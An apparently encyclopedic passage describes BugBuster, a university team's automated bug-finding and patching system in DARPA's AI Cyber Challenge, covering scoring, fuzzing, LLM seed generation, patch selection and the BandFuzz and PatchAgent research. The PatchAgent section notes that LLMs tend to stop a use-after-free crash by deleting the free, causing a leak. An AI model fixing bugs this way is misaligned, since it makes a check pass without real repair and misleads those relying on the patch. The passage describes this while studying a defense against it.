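# BugBuster: team 42-b3yond-6ug's cyber reasoning system in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

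## The AI Cyber Challenge, its scoring and the team

BugBuster is a program that finds and repairs security flaws in C and Java software without human help. It placed sixth of seven in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It had the second-highest score for finding flaws and the highest for judging bug reports, but earned very few points for repairs.

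A cyber reasoning system (CRS), the contest's term for such a program, searches a piece of software's source code for vulnerabilities, proves that they are real and writes patches for them. Each finalist team built its own CRS. 42-b3yond-6ug, a group of students and professors from several universities led by Northwestern University, built BugBuster.

### How a fuzzer finds a bug

Suppose a photo program written in C reads the title stored in an image file. One byte gives the title's length, and the text follows it. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory, then copies as many bytes from the file as the length byte specifies. If the length byte is 200, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of that space and overwrites whatever is stored there. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those 136 bytes well can sometimes take control of the program. The fix may be a single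 line that rejects any title longer than 64 bytes.

Fuzzing finds such bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer starts from a few ordinary image files, called seeds (a collection of seeds is a corpus). It changes bytes in them more or less at random and runs the program on each altered copy. Most fuzzers also keep any copy that reaches code no earlier input had reached, and alter it further. Eventually, one of these changes sets the length byte to 200.

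A fuzzer can't click through a photo program's menus, so a small program called a harness passes the fuzzer's bytes directly to the function that reads titles. The fuzzer can only trigger bugs in code that the harness reaches.

The other piece is the sanitizer, which is checking code that the compiler builds into the program. An overflow often does no visible damage, since the neighboring memory may hold nothing important, and the fuzzer would then miss it. The sanitizer stops the program at the first write outside the 64 bytes and reports the kind of fault and its place in the code. Java prevents most overflows, so sanitizers for Java look for other faults, such as a file name that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

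The image file containing the 200 is a proof of vulnerability (PoV) if it reliably triggers the crash when someone else runs it through the same harness.

### The contest

DARPA ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research. It focused on open-source software that hospitals, utilities and other critical services depend on. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 teams at the start in *SoK*, a study of the contest based on its database and the finalists' code. A semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. Three unscored exhibition rounds followed in the spring of 2025, and the scored final round was due to open on June 26.

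That round lasted about 143 hours, and the systems had to run without human help. When it opened, DARPA locked the teams out of their own cloud accounts. On the internet, a CRS could reach only the competition's server, approved large language models (LLMs) and whatever it needed to build the software under test. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and $50,000 of LLM credit. Once a system exceeded either budget, its later submissions didn't count. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist a separate $50,000 in credit for development, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

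Zhang and colleagues describe 48 scored tasks based on 24 real open-source codebases, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organizers knew of 63 vulnerabilities in them, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They had written most of these themselves, modeling them on old bugs without copying them exactly, so that an LLM could not recall the answers from its training data. Eight tasks contained no planted vulnerability, but a CRS could still score on these, as on any task, by finding a genuine flaw that nobody had planted. Every task used the build format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing of open-source projects, and the scored ones came with harnesses.

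Sixteen of the tasks were full scans, in which a CRS had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. The other 32 were delta scans, in which the CRS received a codebase and a proposed change to it, and had six hours to find bugs that the change introduced or exposed. For example, a change could introduce a bug by deleting the length check from the photo program. It could expose one by switching on a title reader that had been faulty for years but that the program had never used. That bug also counts, because no input could trigger it before the change.

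### Submissions and scoring

A CRS could send in four kinds of answer. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines them and sets their value.

A PoV had to crash the program reproducibly through one of the task's harnesses. The crash did not have to come from a sanitizer. If a team sent several PoVs for the same vulnerability, only the last one scored, and the extra ones did not lower the team's accuracy.

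Patches had to meet much stricter requirements. A patch could change only C or Java source code and had to leave the harness alone. The patched project had to build and pass its functional tests, so a patch that stopped the crash by making the photo program refuse every title would not score. The patch also had to stop every known PoV for the vulnerability, including those from rival teams and the organizers. A CRS could therefore write a patch that stopped its own PoV and still earn nothing, but a team could also score by patching a bug it had never managed to trigger.

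The third kind of answer was a judgment on a SARIF report. SARIF is a standard format for warnings from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. During the final, the organizers sent out 13 such reports, eight correct and five incorrect. The CRS had to label each one correct or incorrect and give a written reason. A report might claim that a certain line of the title reader has a buffer overflow. If that line is safe, the right label is "incorrect", even if the file has a real bug elsewhere.

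Finally, a bundle linked a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report, or any two of them, as belonging to one vulnerability.

The basic weights are 2 points for a PoV, 6 for a patch and 1 for a SARIF judgment. (A blog post by a member of the BugBuster team gives 5 for a patch. The official guide and Zhang and colleagues both have 6.) Each weight shrinks with time, by the factor

τ = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

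so that an instant answer earns full value and one at the deadline earns half. For PoVs and patches the clock starts with the task, for SARIF judgments with the arrival of the report.

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch adds half of what the two have earned. Linking a SARIF report as well adds 3 points, for a maximum of 7 per bundle. A bundle that correctly links a report to only a PoV earns 1 point, and one that correctly links a report to only a patch earns 2. If any link is wrong, the bundle's value becomes negative.

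The sum of all this for a task is then multiplied by the accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of accurate submissions among those that count as either accurate or inaccurate. PoVs that do not reproduce lower r. So do patches that fix nothing, surplus patches for a bug that another patch already covers, wrong or superseded SARIF judgments, and bad bundles. A patch that builds but fails the functional tests has no effect on r, since programmers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

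In a full scan of the photo program, for example, the CRS submits its PoV after three of the 12 hours, when τ is 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits its patch after six hours, when τ is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375.

Those are three accurate submissions. If the CRS has also sent three inaccurate ones, r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score falls to 8.79. With nine inaccurate submissions, r would be 0.25 and the score about 6.41. The penalty is therefore mild when half the submissions are wrong and much larger when most of them are.

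Losing the patch lowers the score far more. A CRS that finds the same bug at the same moment but never submits a patch scores 1.75 points instead of 9.375, because it also loses the bundle's points. If it submits and bundles a patch that does not stop the crash, it scores about 0.70, because the bundle is now worth −0.875 and two of the three submissions are inaccurate. This scoring largely explains BugBuster's result in the final, where a fault in its patch submission left it with few patch points.

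DARPA last clarified the rules on duplicates and accuracy in the version of the guide it issued on June 6, 2025, twenty days before the scored round was due to open.

### The team

Xinyu Xing, an associate professor of computer science at Northwestern, led the team with his colleague Yan Chen. The 42 in the team's name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which it is the answer to everything, and "b3yond-6ug" refers to the aim of going beyond finding bugs to fixing them. Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems* names six Northwestern doctoral students among the members. Two of them, Wenxuan Shi and Zheng Yu, are first authors on papers about fuzzing and automated patching, and the team simplified the methods in those papers for BugBuster.

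The list of partner universities changed between the two stages of the contest. University of Waterloo's *Waterloo CS student and professor on international team winning $2 million* (2024) lists six: Northwestern, Waterloo, Utah, Colorado Boulder, Johns Hopkins and New Hampshire. DARPA (2025) listed the same universities except Johns Hopkins. About 15 people worked full-time on the system for the final, according to the blog post *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, who was a core member of the team and its main tester. The team also hired a few professional programmers for specific engineering jobs.

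42-b3yond-6ug first received money from the contest in March 2024, through a track for small businesses. Government experts scored written proposals on feasibility, technical soundness, plans for open-source release and completeness, and the best seven received $1 million each to develop their systems. DARPA (2024) lists 42-b3yond-6ug among the seven and gives its company as Net Shield LLC. The team received another $2 million for advancing from the semifinal.

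### The 2024 semifinal

The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. It was much smaller than the final. The systems ran for one day on five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. Each project got about four hours, as lkmidas remembers it. Only PoVs and patches counted, and a team could submit a patch only for a bug that the team itself had proved. The organizers had planted 59 vulnerabilities, according to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Together, the systems found 22 and patched 15.

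The bar for advancing was correspondingly low. According to AIxCC's results page, a team had to find vulnerabilities in more than one class to place in the top seven. There were eight classes, four for C and four for Java. The C classes included out-of-bounds reads and writes, such as the photo program's overflow.

The first BugBuster was a fixed system of three machines (nodes) managed by Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of computers. It combined static analysis with three existing fuzzers (AFL for ordinary C programs, Jazzer for Java and Syzkaller for the Linux kernel) and used an LLM agent to write patches. It found bugs in four of the eight classes and patched bugs in two, according to lkmidas, who cites the official summary and no longer had the exact number of bugs.

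He also says that 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a bug in the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported discoveries in all five projects, so at least one system found a kernel bug, but DARPA did not credit a team. The organizers dropped the kernel from the final, so the ability to find kernel bugs was of no further use in the contest.

On one or two of the five projects, the system did nothing. The team found from its logs that build errors of a kind it had never tested for had stopped BugBuster before its fuzzers could make any progress. These failures, more than any bugs the fuzzers had missed, persuaded the team to put stability first in the version for the final. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* lists the two versions as separate releases.

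## How BugBuster works, from its builders' account and its code

BugBuster finds bugs by fuzzing and uses LLMs to prepare seeds, judge SARIF reports and write patches. lkmidas described its parts about 12 hours before DARPA announced the final's results, so he didn't know the scores. In Zhang and colleagues' study, at least two security experts reviewed each finalist's submitted code. The two descriptions agree on most points.

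### From task to fuzzer

BugBuster consists of about a dozen programs, called components, that run on a Kubernetes cluster in Azure. The gateway receives each task's source code, build files and, for a delta scan, the proposed change, and stores them in a database. The scheduler detects the new entry, divides the work into jobs and sends them to the other components through RabbitMQ, a program that manages message queues. Components write their results to the database or shared storage, where the next component reads them.

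Each machine in the cluster has 32 processor cores. A component that needs more capacity can run more threads on one machine, or Kubernetes can start more copies of it on other machines. The number of copies of the busiest components rises and falls with the number of tasks in progress.

The fuzzers are among the first components to receive a job. They take the harnesses and a corpus and return inputs that crash the program. The largest group, b3fuzz, handles only C and uses the team's own fuzzing strategies, including a simplified form of BandFuzz, the team's method for dividing time among several fuzzers. A second group runs libFuzzer, the default fuzzer in OSS-Fuzz, on C and, through Jazzer, on Java. The third group, the directed fuzzers, works only on delta scans. Zhang and colleagues found that the team had added AFL++, a successor to AFL, for C but no extra fuzzer for Java.

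BugBuster also gives its fuzzers dictionaries, which are lists of byte strings extracted from the code under test. If the photo program rejects every file that does not begin with a certain eight-byte marker, random changes will almost never produce a valid file, but a fuzzer with the marker in its dictionary can insert it.

Fuzzers running in parallel soon accumulate seeds, many of which reach the same code. A component called cmin periodically selects a smaller set from the whole collection, based on code coverage (which parts of the program each seed reaches), and puts it in shared storage for the fuzzers to use.

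### Slicing for delta scans

In a delta scan, BugBuster's directed fuzzers concentrate on reaching the functions that the change touches. They send the names of those functions to the slicing component. Program slicing reduces a program to the parts that are relevant to a chosen point in it. The component returns the chains of function calls that lead from a harness to the changed functions.

A fuzzer normally uses small probes, which the compiler inserts throughout the program, to track which code an input reaches. The directed fuzzers use probes only along the slice. For example, if the change deletes the length check from the title reader, the slice runs from the harness through the file parser to the title reader and leaves out the code that converts colors. An input that reaches new code only in the color conversion no longer counts as progress, so the fuzzer does not spend time altering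 it.

The slicing component uses LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, for C code and WALA, a program analysis library, for Java. The C part failed in the first exhibition round because the team's LLVM 14 could not compile one proposed change that contained code in C23, a recent version of C.

Moving to LLVM 18 solved that problem but created another. C programs often call a function through a pointer, a stored memory address, so the call does not name the function that will run. Older versions of LLVM recorded the type of data each pointer refers to, which helps an analysis narrow down the candidates. Newer versions do not record this. According to lkmidas, the change undermined the team's method for mapping which functions call which, and they had to devise a new one.

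### Seeds from an LLM

While the fuzzers start up, a component called seedgen receives the same task. Its LLM agent reads the harnesses and the code they test, and writes Python scripts that generate seeds. For the photo program, a script might write a valid image header, choose a title length at random and add a title of that length.

In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that the LLM writes a script instead of the seeds themselves because an LLM produces text, and many programs expect binary files. A script is text, but running it can produce files in any format, and as many as the fuzzer needs.

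Their system, SeedMind, which the team used in the contest, improves its scripts in a loop. It first shows the LLM the harness's entry function and asks for a script. It runs the script to make 1,000 inputs and measures which branches of the program they reach. It then shows the LLM the functions that the inputs only partly covered, with the missed lines marked. If these don't fit in the prompt, SeedMind drops functions, starting with those deepest in the chain of calls. The LLM suggests improvements and then, in a separate step, writes a new script that follows them. If a script fails to run, SeedMind sends the error message to the LLM so it can fix the script.

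Shi and colleagues tested this on 674 harnesses from 166 C and C++ programs in OSS-Fuzz, with 30 minutes and a soft limit of $0.50 per harness. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the seeds reached 87.7% as much code as the corpora people had collected for the same harnesses, and did better on 268 of them. The seeds also reached 23.3% more code than those from a simpler Google tool that also has an LLM write Python scripts.

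The researchers then gave the seeds to three fuzzers on MAGMA, a benchmark of real bugs in nine open-source projects. Each run lasted 24 hours, and they repeated it five times. The fuzzers found these numbers of bugs:

| Fuzzer | No seeds | Seeds collected by people | SeedMind seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 15 | 24 | 27 |
| Honggfuzz | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| AFL | 6 | 17 | 14 |

The fuzzers clearly did better with SeedMind's seeds than with none, but two of the three found more bugs with seeds people had collected. MAGMA's projects also read common formats such as PNG, PDF and XML, which are well covered in LLM training data. The results are therefore weaker evidence about programs with custom formats, and neither test included Java.

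In the final, seedgen used three strategies, called Full, Mini and MCP, to get some seeds quickly and to vary them. (MCP is presumably the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect LLMs to other software.) This version may have been simpler than SeedMind. Zhang and colleagues report that it generated seeds for the start of fuzzing. Unlike some rivals, it did not generate seeds to get past particular points where the fuzzers were stuck.

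The semifinal version had a more ambitious method for Java. *Hardening the Fuzzing Ecosystem Through Automated Seed Generation* (Wu, 2025) describes how BugBuster extracted the code that checks a program's input and had an LLM derive a grammar, a formal description of valid inputs. This can help with bugs like one of the semifinal's Java bugs, which an input could reach only if it contained a phrase whose hash, a value computed from the phrase, matched the hash of a phrase in the source code. Comparing the two hashes doesn't show a fuzzer how to change the input, but an LLM can read the phrase in the code and copy it.

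In Wu's test on ten known Java vulnerabilities, the method triggered six within two minutes, and standard Jazzer triggered none of those six in that time. Wu left the team after the semifinal, and Zhang and colleagues found no grammar-based generation in the final version. lkmidas recalls that colleagues who had researched fuzzing thought grammars had not worked very well.

Besides generating new seeds, BugBuster reuses old ones. Before the contest, the team collected inputs that had triggered public vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects and sorted them by file type and data type. The corpus grabber looks up the project under test in this collection. If the project isn't there, a small LLM agent reads its harnesses and picks a suitable type of stored corpus, which for the photo program might be JPEG files.

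Unlike five of the seven finalists' systems, BugBuster does not use an LLM to write a crashing input directly. In RoboDuck, a CRS built by the security company Theori, LLM agents judge which suspected bugs are real and then write scripts to trigger them. Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only finalist with a full pipeline for producing PoVs without fuzzing, though RoboDuck also passes failed attempts to fuzzers as seeds.

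### From crash to bug profile

The triage component reruns each crashing input. It discards inputs that no longer cause a crash and groups the rest into bug profiles by where in the code the program crashed and what kind of fault the sanitizer reported. A thousand image files that overflow the title buffer at the same line therefore produce one profile. The submitter, which checks the database at intervals, then sends a PoV to the competition server.

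This rule often splits one bug into several profiles, because the same mistake can cause crashes in different places. The team saw many such duplicates in the second exhibition round. It also tried matching the sequence of function calls before each crash and asking an LLM to compare the bugs, but both methods sometimes merged different bugs, so it kept the simple rule. That made sense under the contest's scoring, because an extra PoV for the same bug did not lower accuracy, but a wrongly merged bug could go unreported.

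### Choosing which patches to submit

Duplicate patches did lower accuracy, so BugBuster handles them more strictly. The patch agent, an LLM that can look up code, receives one crash report from one bug profile and returns a patch. Several copies run in parallel. The patch reproducer then tests each patch against the PoVs of the other profiles.

Suppose the photo program reads both titles and captions. A shared function reads the length byte without checking it, and two other functions then copy the text into 64-byte spaces. The fuzzers trigger crashes in both copying functions, and triage creates profile A for titles and profile B for captions. If the patch for each profile adds the missing check to the shared function, it also stops the other profile's PoVs. BugBuster then treats the two profiles as one bug and submits only one patch.

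The patch agent might instead add a check to each copying function in a separate patch. Neither patch then stops the other's PoVs, and BugBuster submits both. If the organizers count the missing check as a single vulnerability, neither patch scores, because neither stops every PoV for that vulnerability.

In another case, patch A corrects the shared function and patch B corrects only the caption reader, so patch A stops both crashes and patch B stops only one. BugBuster looks for a minimal set, the fewest patches that together stop all known PoVs. Here that set contains only patch A.

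Zhang and colleagues found that BugBuster makes this calculation once an hour, considers only PoVs that its previously chosen patches don't cover, and submits the chosen patches immediately. The other three finalists that computed minimal sets did so whenever a new PoV appeared. Waiting lets BugBuster compare more patches at once, but an hour's delay takes 0.5 points off a 6-point patch in a delta scan and 0.25 in a full scan. One surplus patch alongside three accurate submissions lowers a task's score by only about 0.4%, so the hourly schedule was worthwhile only if it prevented many duplicate submissions.

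Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), an overview by a security company that was also a finalist, credits 42-b3yond-6ug with "super patches". It appeared on August 7, 2025, more than two weeks before the date AIxCC had set for releasing BugBuster's code. At the time, outsiders knew the system mainly from a podcast interview. Zhang and colleagues' review of the code lists no technique of that name. The closest match is the minimal set, in which one patch can cover several profiles. But the patch agent works from a single crash report, so any patch that fixes several crashes does so incidentally.

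Finally, the submitter bundles each patch with its PoV. It does not link SARIF reports to either, so no bundle could earn the extra 3 points for being complete. With eight correct reports in the final, the team missed at most 24 points this way.

### Judging SARIF reports

BugBuster's SARIF component classifies a report as correct or incorrect. It checks that the file, function and line named in the report exist, and an LLM then judges the claim. The LLM has the full report and any crash logs, and it can look up more of the code.

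The two accounts differ on the order of the steps. According to lkmidas, the component first checks whether BugBuster has already found the bug, and turns to the LLM only if it has not. According to Zhang and colleagues, the LLM judges the report first, and the component looks for a matching PoV only if the LLM is unsure. Their account is the better guide to the final because it is based on the submitted code. The order matters because an LLM that judges first can reject a correct report even when the fuzzers have already produced a working PoV.

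Either way, BugBuster could label a report incorrect. Three finalists, including the winner, Team Atlanta, relied mainly on matching PoVs and submitted only "correct" verdicts, so they could not score points on the five false reports.

### The models

Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as the model families for the patch agent. The contest's records show spending by the team on OpenAI and Anthropic models but none on Gemini. Most likely, the code supported Gemini but did not call it during the final. Gemini was probably not a backup, because lkmidas says the team considered switching models when one failed or reached its usage limit, but never built this.

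### What broke in the exhibition rounds

Much of this design came out of failures in spring 2025. The first exhibition round was far larger than any test the team had run. Halfway through, b3fuzz stopped working because its seed collection had grown so large that compressing and unpacking it took too long. The team wrote cmin in response. Triage also fell behind the fuzzers, and the team had to speed it up.

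The second round was larger again. cmin then relied on a tool from AFL, which could no longer finish in the time between runs, so the team wrote its own algorithm. Seedgen and the patch agent hit the LLM providers' usage limits, so the team had to restrict how many copies ran at once. The team also replaced the fixed-size cluster with one that scaled automatically. RabbitMQ crashed under the load and interrupted other components. The team discussed replacing it, but kept it and made each component better at recovering from queue errors.

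The system was almost complete after the third round, but the organizers then issued their final rulings on duplicates and accuracy. In response, the team wrote the patch reproducer and a separate patch submitter very close to the deadline, which lkmidas calls "a nightmare for testing". A fault in patch submission lost BugBuster most of its patch points in the final.

### Testing, and the choice of stability

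The team had started testing early. It gathered more than 200 bugs in over 80 projects from public records of vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. Many were unusable because, for example, some projects listed as C were really C++ and others would not build with the contest's tools. That left about 80 bugs in 40 projects, plus the tasks from the exhibition rounds.

The team tested BugBuster while developing it and usually restarted the test whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran without interruption for long, although the final would require it to run for days. Early on, something broke so often that lkmidas hardly had a chance to measure how many bugs the system could find. Faults that produced no error message, such as a wrong setting that made a component work poorly, could go unnoticed for a long time. Better logs and more help from each component's developers later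 improved matters.

Xing had argued from the start for using proven methods and making them as stable as possible. Some members disagreed because, as researchers, they wanted to try something new. After build errors in the semifinal, the team adopted the principle "Keep It Simple & Stable". Zhang and colleagues likewise describe BugBuster as pragmatic, with LLMs in auxiliary roles in finding bugs. Trail of Bits grouped BugBuster with Team Atlanta's system as a "hybrid" that balances AI and traditional methods, but BugBuster relied mostly on traditional methods to find bugs.

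lkmidas later came to think that the team had underrated the alternative. Its members had expected all the finalists to build similar systems and had not believed that one based mainly on LLMs could work well. After he heard the other teams describe their designs in podcast interviews, he wrote that they had been "proven very wrong", and he named RoboDuck as the most innovative of the seven. He still considered stability a logical choice for a contest that allowed no human intervention, but thought that the team could have explored more new ideas.

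## The fuzzing scheduler and the patch-writing agent: methods and laboratory tests

The team simplified two published methods for BugBuster: BandFuzz, its fuzzing scheduler, and PatchAgent, which uses an LLM to repair bugs. The published test results are for the research versions, not the code that ran in the final.

### Why several fuzzers can beat one

Every fuzzer has its own rules for choosing and altering inputs, and rules that suit one program can fail on another. *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. AFL got stuck at the checks on the input's format and reached about 1% of the highest coverage recorded, while AFL++ got past them and reached 90%. LAF-Intel, a variant of AFL++, did slightly better than AFL++ on a font converter but covered only half as much of an XML library.

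Fuzzers can also share inputs, so once one gets past a difficult check, the others can start from the input that passed it.

Some earlier systems ran each fuzzer on its own processor core, so they needed more computing power than a single fuzzer. BandFuzz can run ten fuzzers in turn on one core, in rounds of about two minutes. In each round, it picks a fuzzer, gives it the seeds the others have found since its last turn, runs it, and adds any new seeds to a shared pool.

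Picking the next fuzzer is a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money on the bad ones.

BandFuzz chooses which fuzzer to run with a standard method called Thompson sampling. For each fuzzer it keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. A good round adds 1 to α and a bad round adds 1 to β. Before each round, BandFuzz draws a random number for every fuzzer from the probability distribution Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α / (α + β) and gets narrower as results accumulate. The fuzzer with the highest draw runs next.

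Suppose AFL++ has had eight good rounds and two bad ones, and Honggfuzz has not run yet. The scheduler draws a number for AFL++ from Beta(9, 3), which has a mean of 0.75, and one for Honggfuzz from Beta(1, 1), where every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If these are the only two fuzzers, Honggfuzz has a one-in-four chance of running next, and a bad round would lower that chance.

What counts as a good round depends on the reward. If BandFuzz simply counted new branches, it would favor fuzzers that find many easy ones. Instead, it values each new branch by how long the fuzzers took to get through it. A branch that a fuzzer first covers in round t is worth

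t − tₚ

where tₚ is the round in which a fuzzer first reached the code just before that branch.

For example, the fuzzers might reach the photo program's check for its eight-byte marker in round 1, but produce no input that passes it until round 40. The fuzzer that produces this input scores 39 for that branch. It scores nothing for the branches the input covers behind the check, because the code leading to them was also first reached in round 40. If another fuzzer covers five more branches just behind the check in round 41, it scores only 5.

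BandFuzz adds up these values for the round and rescales the sum to a reward between 0 and 1, based on the lowest and highest sums so far. A reward of 0.7 gives the round a 70% chance of counting as good. New branches get harder to find over time, which makes old results misleading, so BandFuzz resets all α and β values to 1 every two hours.

### How well the scheduler did

Shi and colleagues compared BandFuzz with nine of the fuzzers it schedules on 21 programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark. They gave each fuzzer one core for 24 hours and repeated every run ten times. A fuzzer's score on a program is its median branch coverage as a percentage of the highest coverage recorded on that program.

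BandFuzz averaged 95.3, AFL++ 94.5 and Honggfuzz, in third place, 81.6. BandFuzz beat AFL++ by more than one point on five programs, with the biggest gain on the font library FreeType (98 to 88), and lost by almost 13 points on one. On the other 15 they were less than a point apart, which FuzzBench treats as chance. Running AFL++ alone would therefore have given most of BandFuzz's lead over the other fuzzers. These scores measure code coverage, and higher coverage does not always lead to more bugs being found.

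The paper also reports that BandFuzz outperformed autofz, an earlier scheduler that alternates between trying all its fuzzers and favoring the best performers. BandFuzz won the fuzzing competition at SBFT 2024, a workshop on software testing, according to SoS-VO's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis*.

Later work suggests that a scheduler may learn little from past rewards alone. In *CAROL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided fuzzing runs on nine MAGMA programs into twelve periods and ranked the fuzzers in each by the measure behind BandFuzz's reward. The rankings in neighboring periods had a correlation of only 0.059, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Rankings from two random halves of the same period were no more alike, with a correlation of 0.057.

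Their own scheduler also uses signals such as how long a fuzzer has waited to run. It triggered 34.2 bugs on average, against 28.4 to 29.0 for three other schedulers that used BandFuzz's reward. Running only the best fuzzer for each program, chosen with hindsight, would have triggered 32.0.

b3fuzz uses a simplified form of BandFuzz, and it is unclear how much of the original remains. Zhang and colleagues list only AFL++ as an added C fuzzer, so the scheduler probably had far fewer than ten fuzzers to choose from. It may still have switched between variants of AFL++, since three of BandFuzz's other fuzzers share the AFL++ framework.

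### From crash report to patch

*PATCHAGENT*, a paper by Yu, Guo and colleagues presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, describes the repair method. PatchAgent needs a PoV, the sanitizer's crash report, the source code and the project's functional tests.

The LLM first reads the crash report. It can then use three commands:

1. View a range of lines in a file.
2. Find where the code defines a function or variable. PatchAgent passes this request to a language server, a program that code editors use for the same purpose.
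3. Test a patch. PatchAgent applies the patch, rebuilds the program, reruns the PoV and then runs the functional tests.

If the patch fails, the LLM receives the result and can view more code or revise the patch. When the LLM uses up its budget for one attempt, PatchAgent restarts it from the beginning.

PatchAgent also rejects patches that stop a use-after-free crash by leaking memory. In a use-after-free bug, a program frees a block of memory and then keeps using it. A common shortcut for an LLM is to delete the line that frees the memory, which stops the crash but causes a leak.

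### A bug in wasm3

Yu and colleagues use a bug in wasm3 to show why the three commands are not enough. wasm3 runs programs written in WebAssembly, a compact format for executable code. Each instruction has a number, which the function GetOpInfo uses to find the instruction's entry in a table. GetOpInfo did not check the number against the table's length, so for some numbers it returned an address past the table's end.

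The program crashed only when the calling function read from that address. By then GetOpInfo had finished, so it did not appear in the crash report's list of active functions.

A plain agent with the three commands retrieved lines 21 to 23, around the crash. It looked up the variable that held the bad address and found the line that called GetOpInfo, but it never opened GetOpInfo. It attributed the crash to the calling function misusing the instruction number, and added a check before the call. The patch failed, and after a restart the agent wrote similar ones.

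A human expert viewed lines 17 to 27 and then opened GetOpInfo. The crash report put the bad address 88 bytes past the table, and the expert worked out from this what was missing. A check inside GetOpInfo fixed the bug.

PatchAgent gives the LLM four kinds of help meant to close this gap. One is report purification, which removes raw memory addresses and other clutter from the crash report and explains the technical terms before the LLM starts. This makes a detail like the name of the table easier to notice.

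PatchAgent's auto correction repairs faulty requests from the LLM. If the LLM requests only three lines, PatchAgent shows more. It also corrects the line numbers in a patch by comparing the patch with the actual code.

With chain compression, PatchAgent takes obvious next steps without waiting for the LLM to request them. In nearly identical wasm3 code, the LLM requests the line that crashed. PatchAgent then looks up the variable on that line, shows the code that sets it and locates GetOpInfo, the faulty function called by that code. This takes one request instead of four.

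Finally, counterexample feedback gives the LLM some of its failed patches, with an instruction not to write similar ones. For example, one program crashed when it tried to copy a missing string. The LLM kept storing a null pointer, which refers to nothing, in place of the copy. But other parts of the program measured the string's length without checking for null, so they would have crashed instead. The correct patch stores an empty string.

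### PatchAgent's results

The researchers tested PatchAgent on 178 real vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ programs. Most came from OSS-Fuzz and the bug-reporting site Huntr. A repair counted as successful if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests.

| Model | Bugs repaired (of 178) | Share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 151 | 84.8% | $2.15 |
| GPT-4o | 139 | 78.1% | $1.75 |
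| Claude 3 Haiku | 128 | 71.9% | $0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 126 | 70.8% | $1.29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 108 | 60.7% | $0.82 |
| At least one of the five | 164 | 92.1% | $6.11 |

The paper's 92% repair rate therefore requires running all five models on each bug. Together, the models repaired all 30 null-pointer and arithmetic bugs, which often need just one extra check. They also repaired 114 of 125 overflows and 20 of 23 bugs like use-after-free, of which the best single model repaired 14.

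One of the successful repairs was in the multimedia program gpac, which deleted an object through one reference and later used it through another. PatchAgent added checks in three functions so that they would return an error instead of using the deleted object.

PatchAgent repaired all 28 of the bugs from the test set of ExtractFix, an older repair tool, while ExtractFix repaired 16. The LLMs' training data could have included some of the published fixes, so the researchers also tested PatchAgent on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended. Using that model, PatchAgent repaired eight. The researchers also submitted ten patches to open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted seven by publication.

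PatchAgent failed on a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. The code called the faulty function through a pointer, and the language server could not identify that function for the LLM.

The researchers measured the effect of the four kinds of help by switching them off one at a time in tests with GPT-4o on 75 of the bugs. The full version repaired 77% of them, compared with 71% without counterexample feedback, 64% without report purification, 63% without chain compression and 39% without auto correction. Auto correction, which fixes the LLM's mistakes with line numbers and formatting, mattered most, so PatchAgent's advantage over a plain agent may be smaller with newer models that make fewer such mistakes.

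### The contest version

Some of PatchAgent's creators worked with other team members to re-engineer it for the contest. Zhang and colleagues found a single agent design in BugBuster's code, which the system could run with 16 combinations of temperature and prompt context. Temperature controls how random an LLM's output is. The prompts differed in, for example, how many failed patches they included. The agent also had repair advice for more than 40 types of weakness from CWE, a standard catalog of software flaws.

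BugBuster tested each patch against every PoV it had for the bug, whereas PatchAgent's tests used a single PoV. This was useful in the contest because a patch also had to stop rival teams' PoVs. However, BugBuster was the only finalist that did not run the patched project's own functional tests.

BugBuster's lack of functional tests probably let some bad patches through. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, such tests rejected about 1,900 patches that had compiled and stopped the PoV, or 5.8% of the 33,336 incorrect patches. Patches like these scored nothing in the final. The team may have left the tests out to save time, because testing patches took up at least 74% of PatchAgent's running time.

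### Simple baselines on the final's bugs

To see how hard the final's 63 planted bugs were, Zhang and colleagues tried basic methods on each. They first ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel for up to six hours, with 16 cores per harness, and counted a bug as found if any of three runs triggered it.

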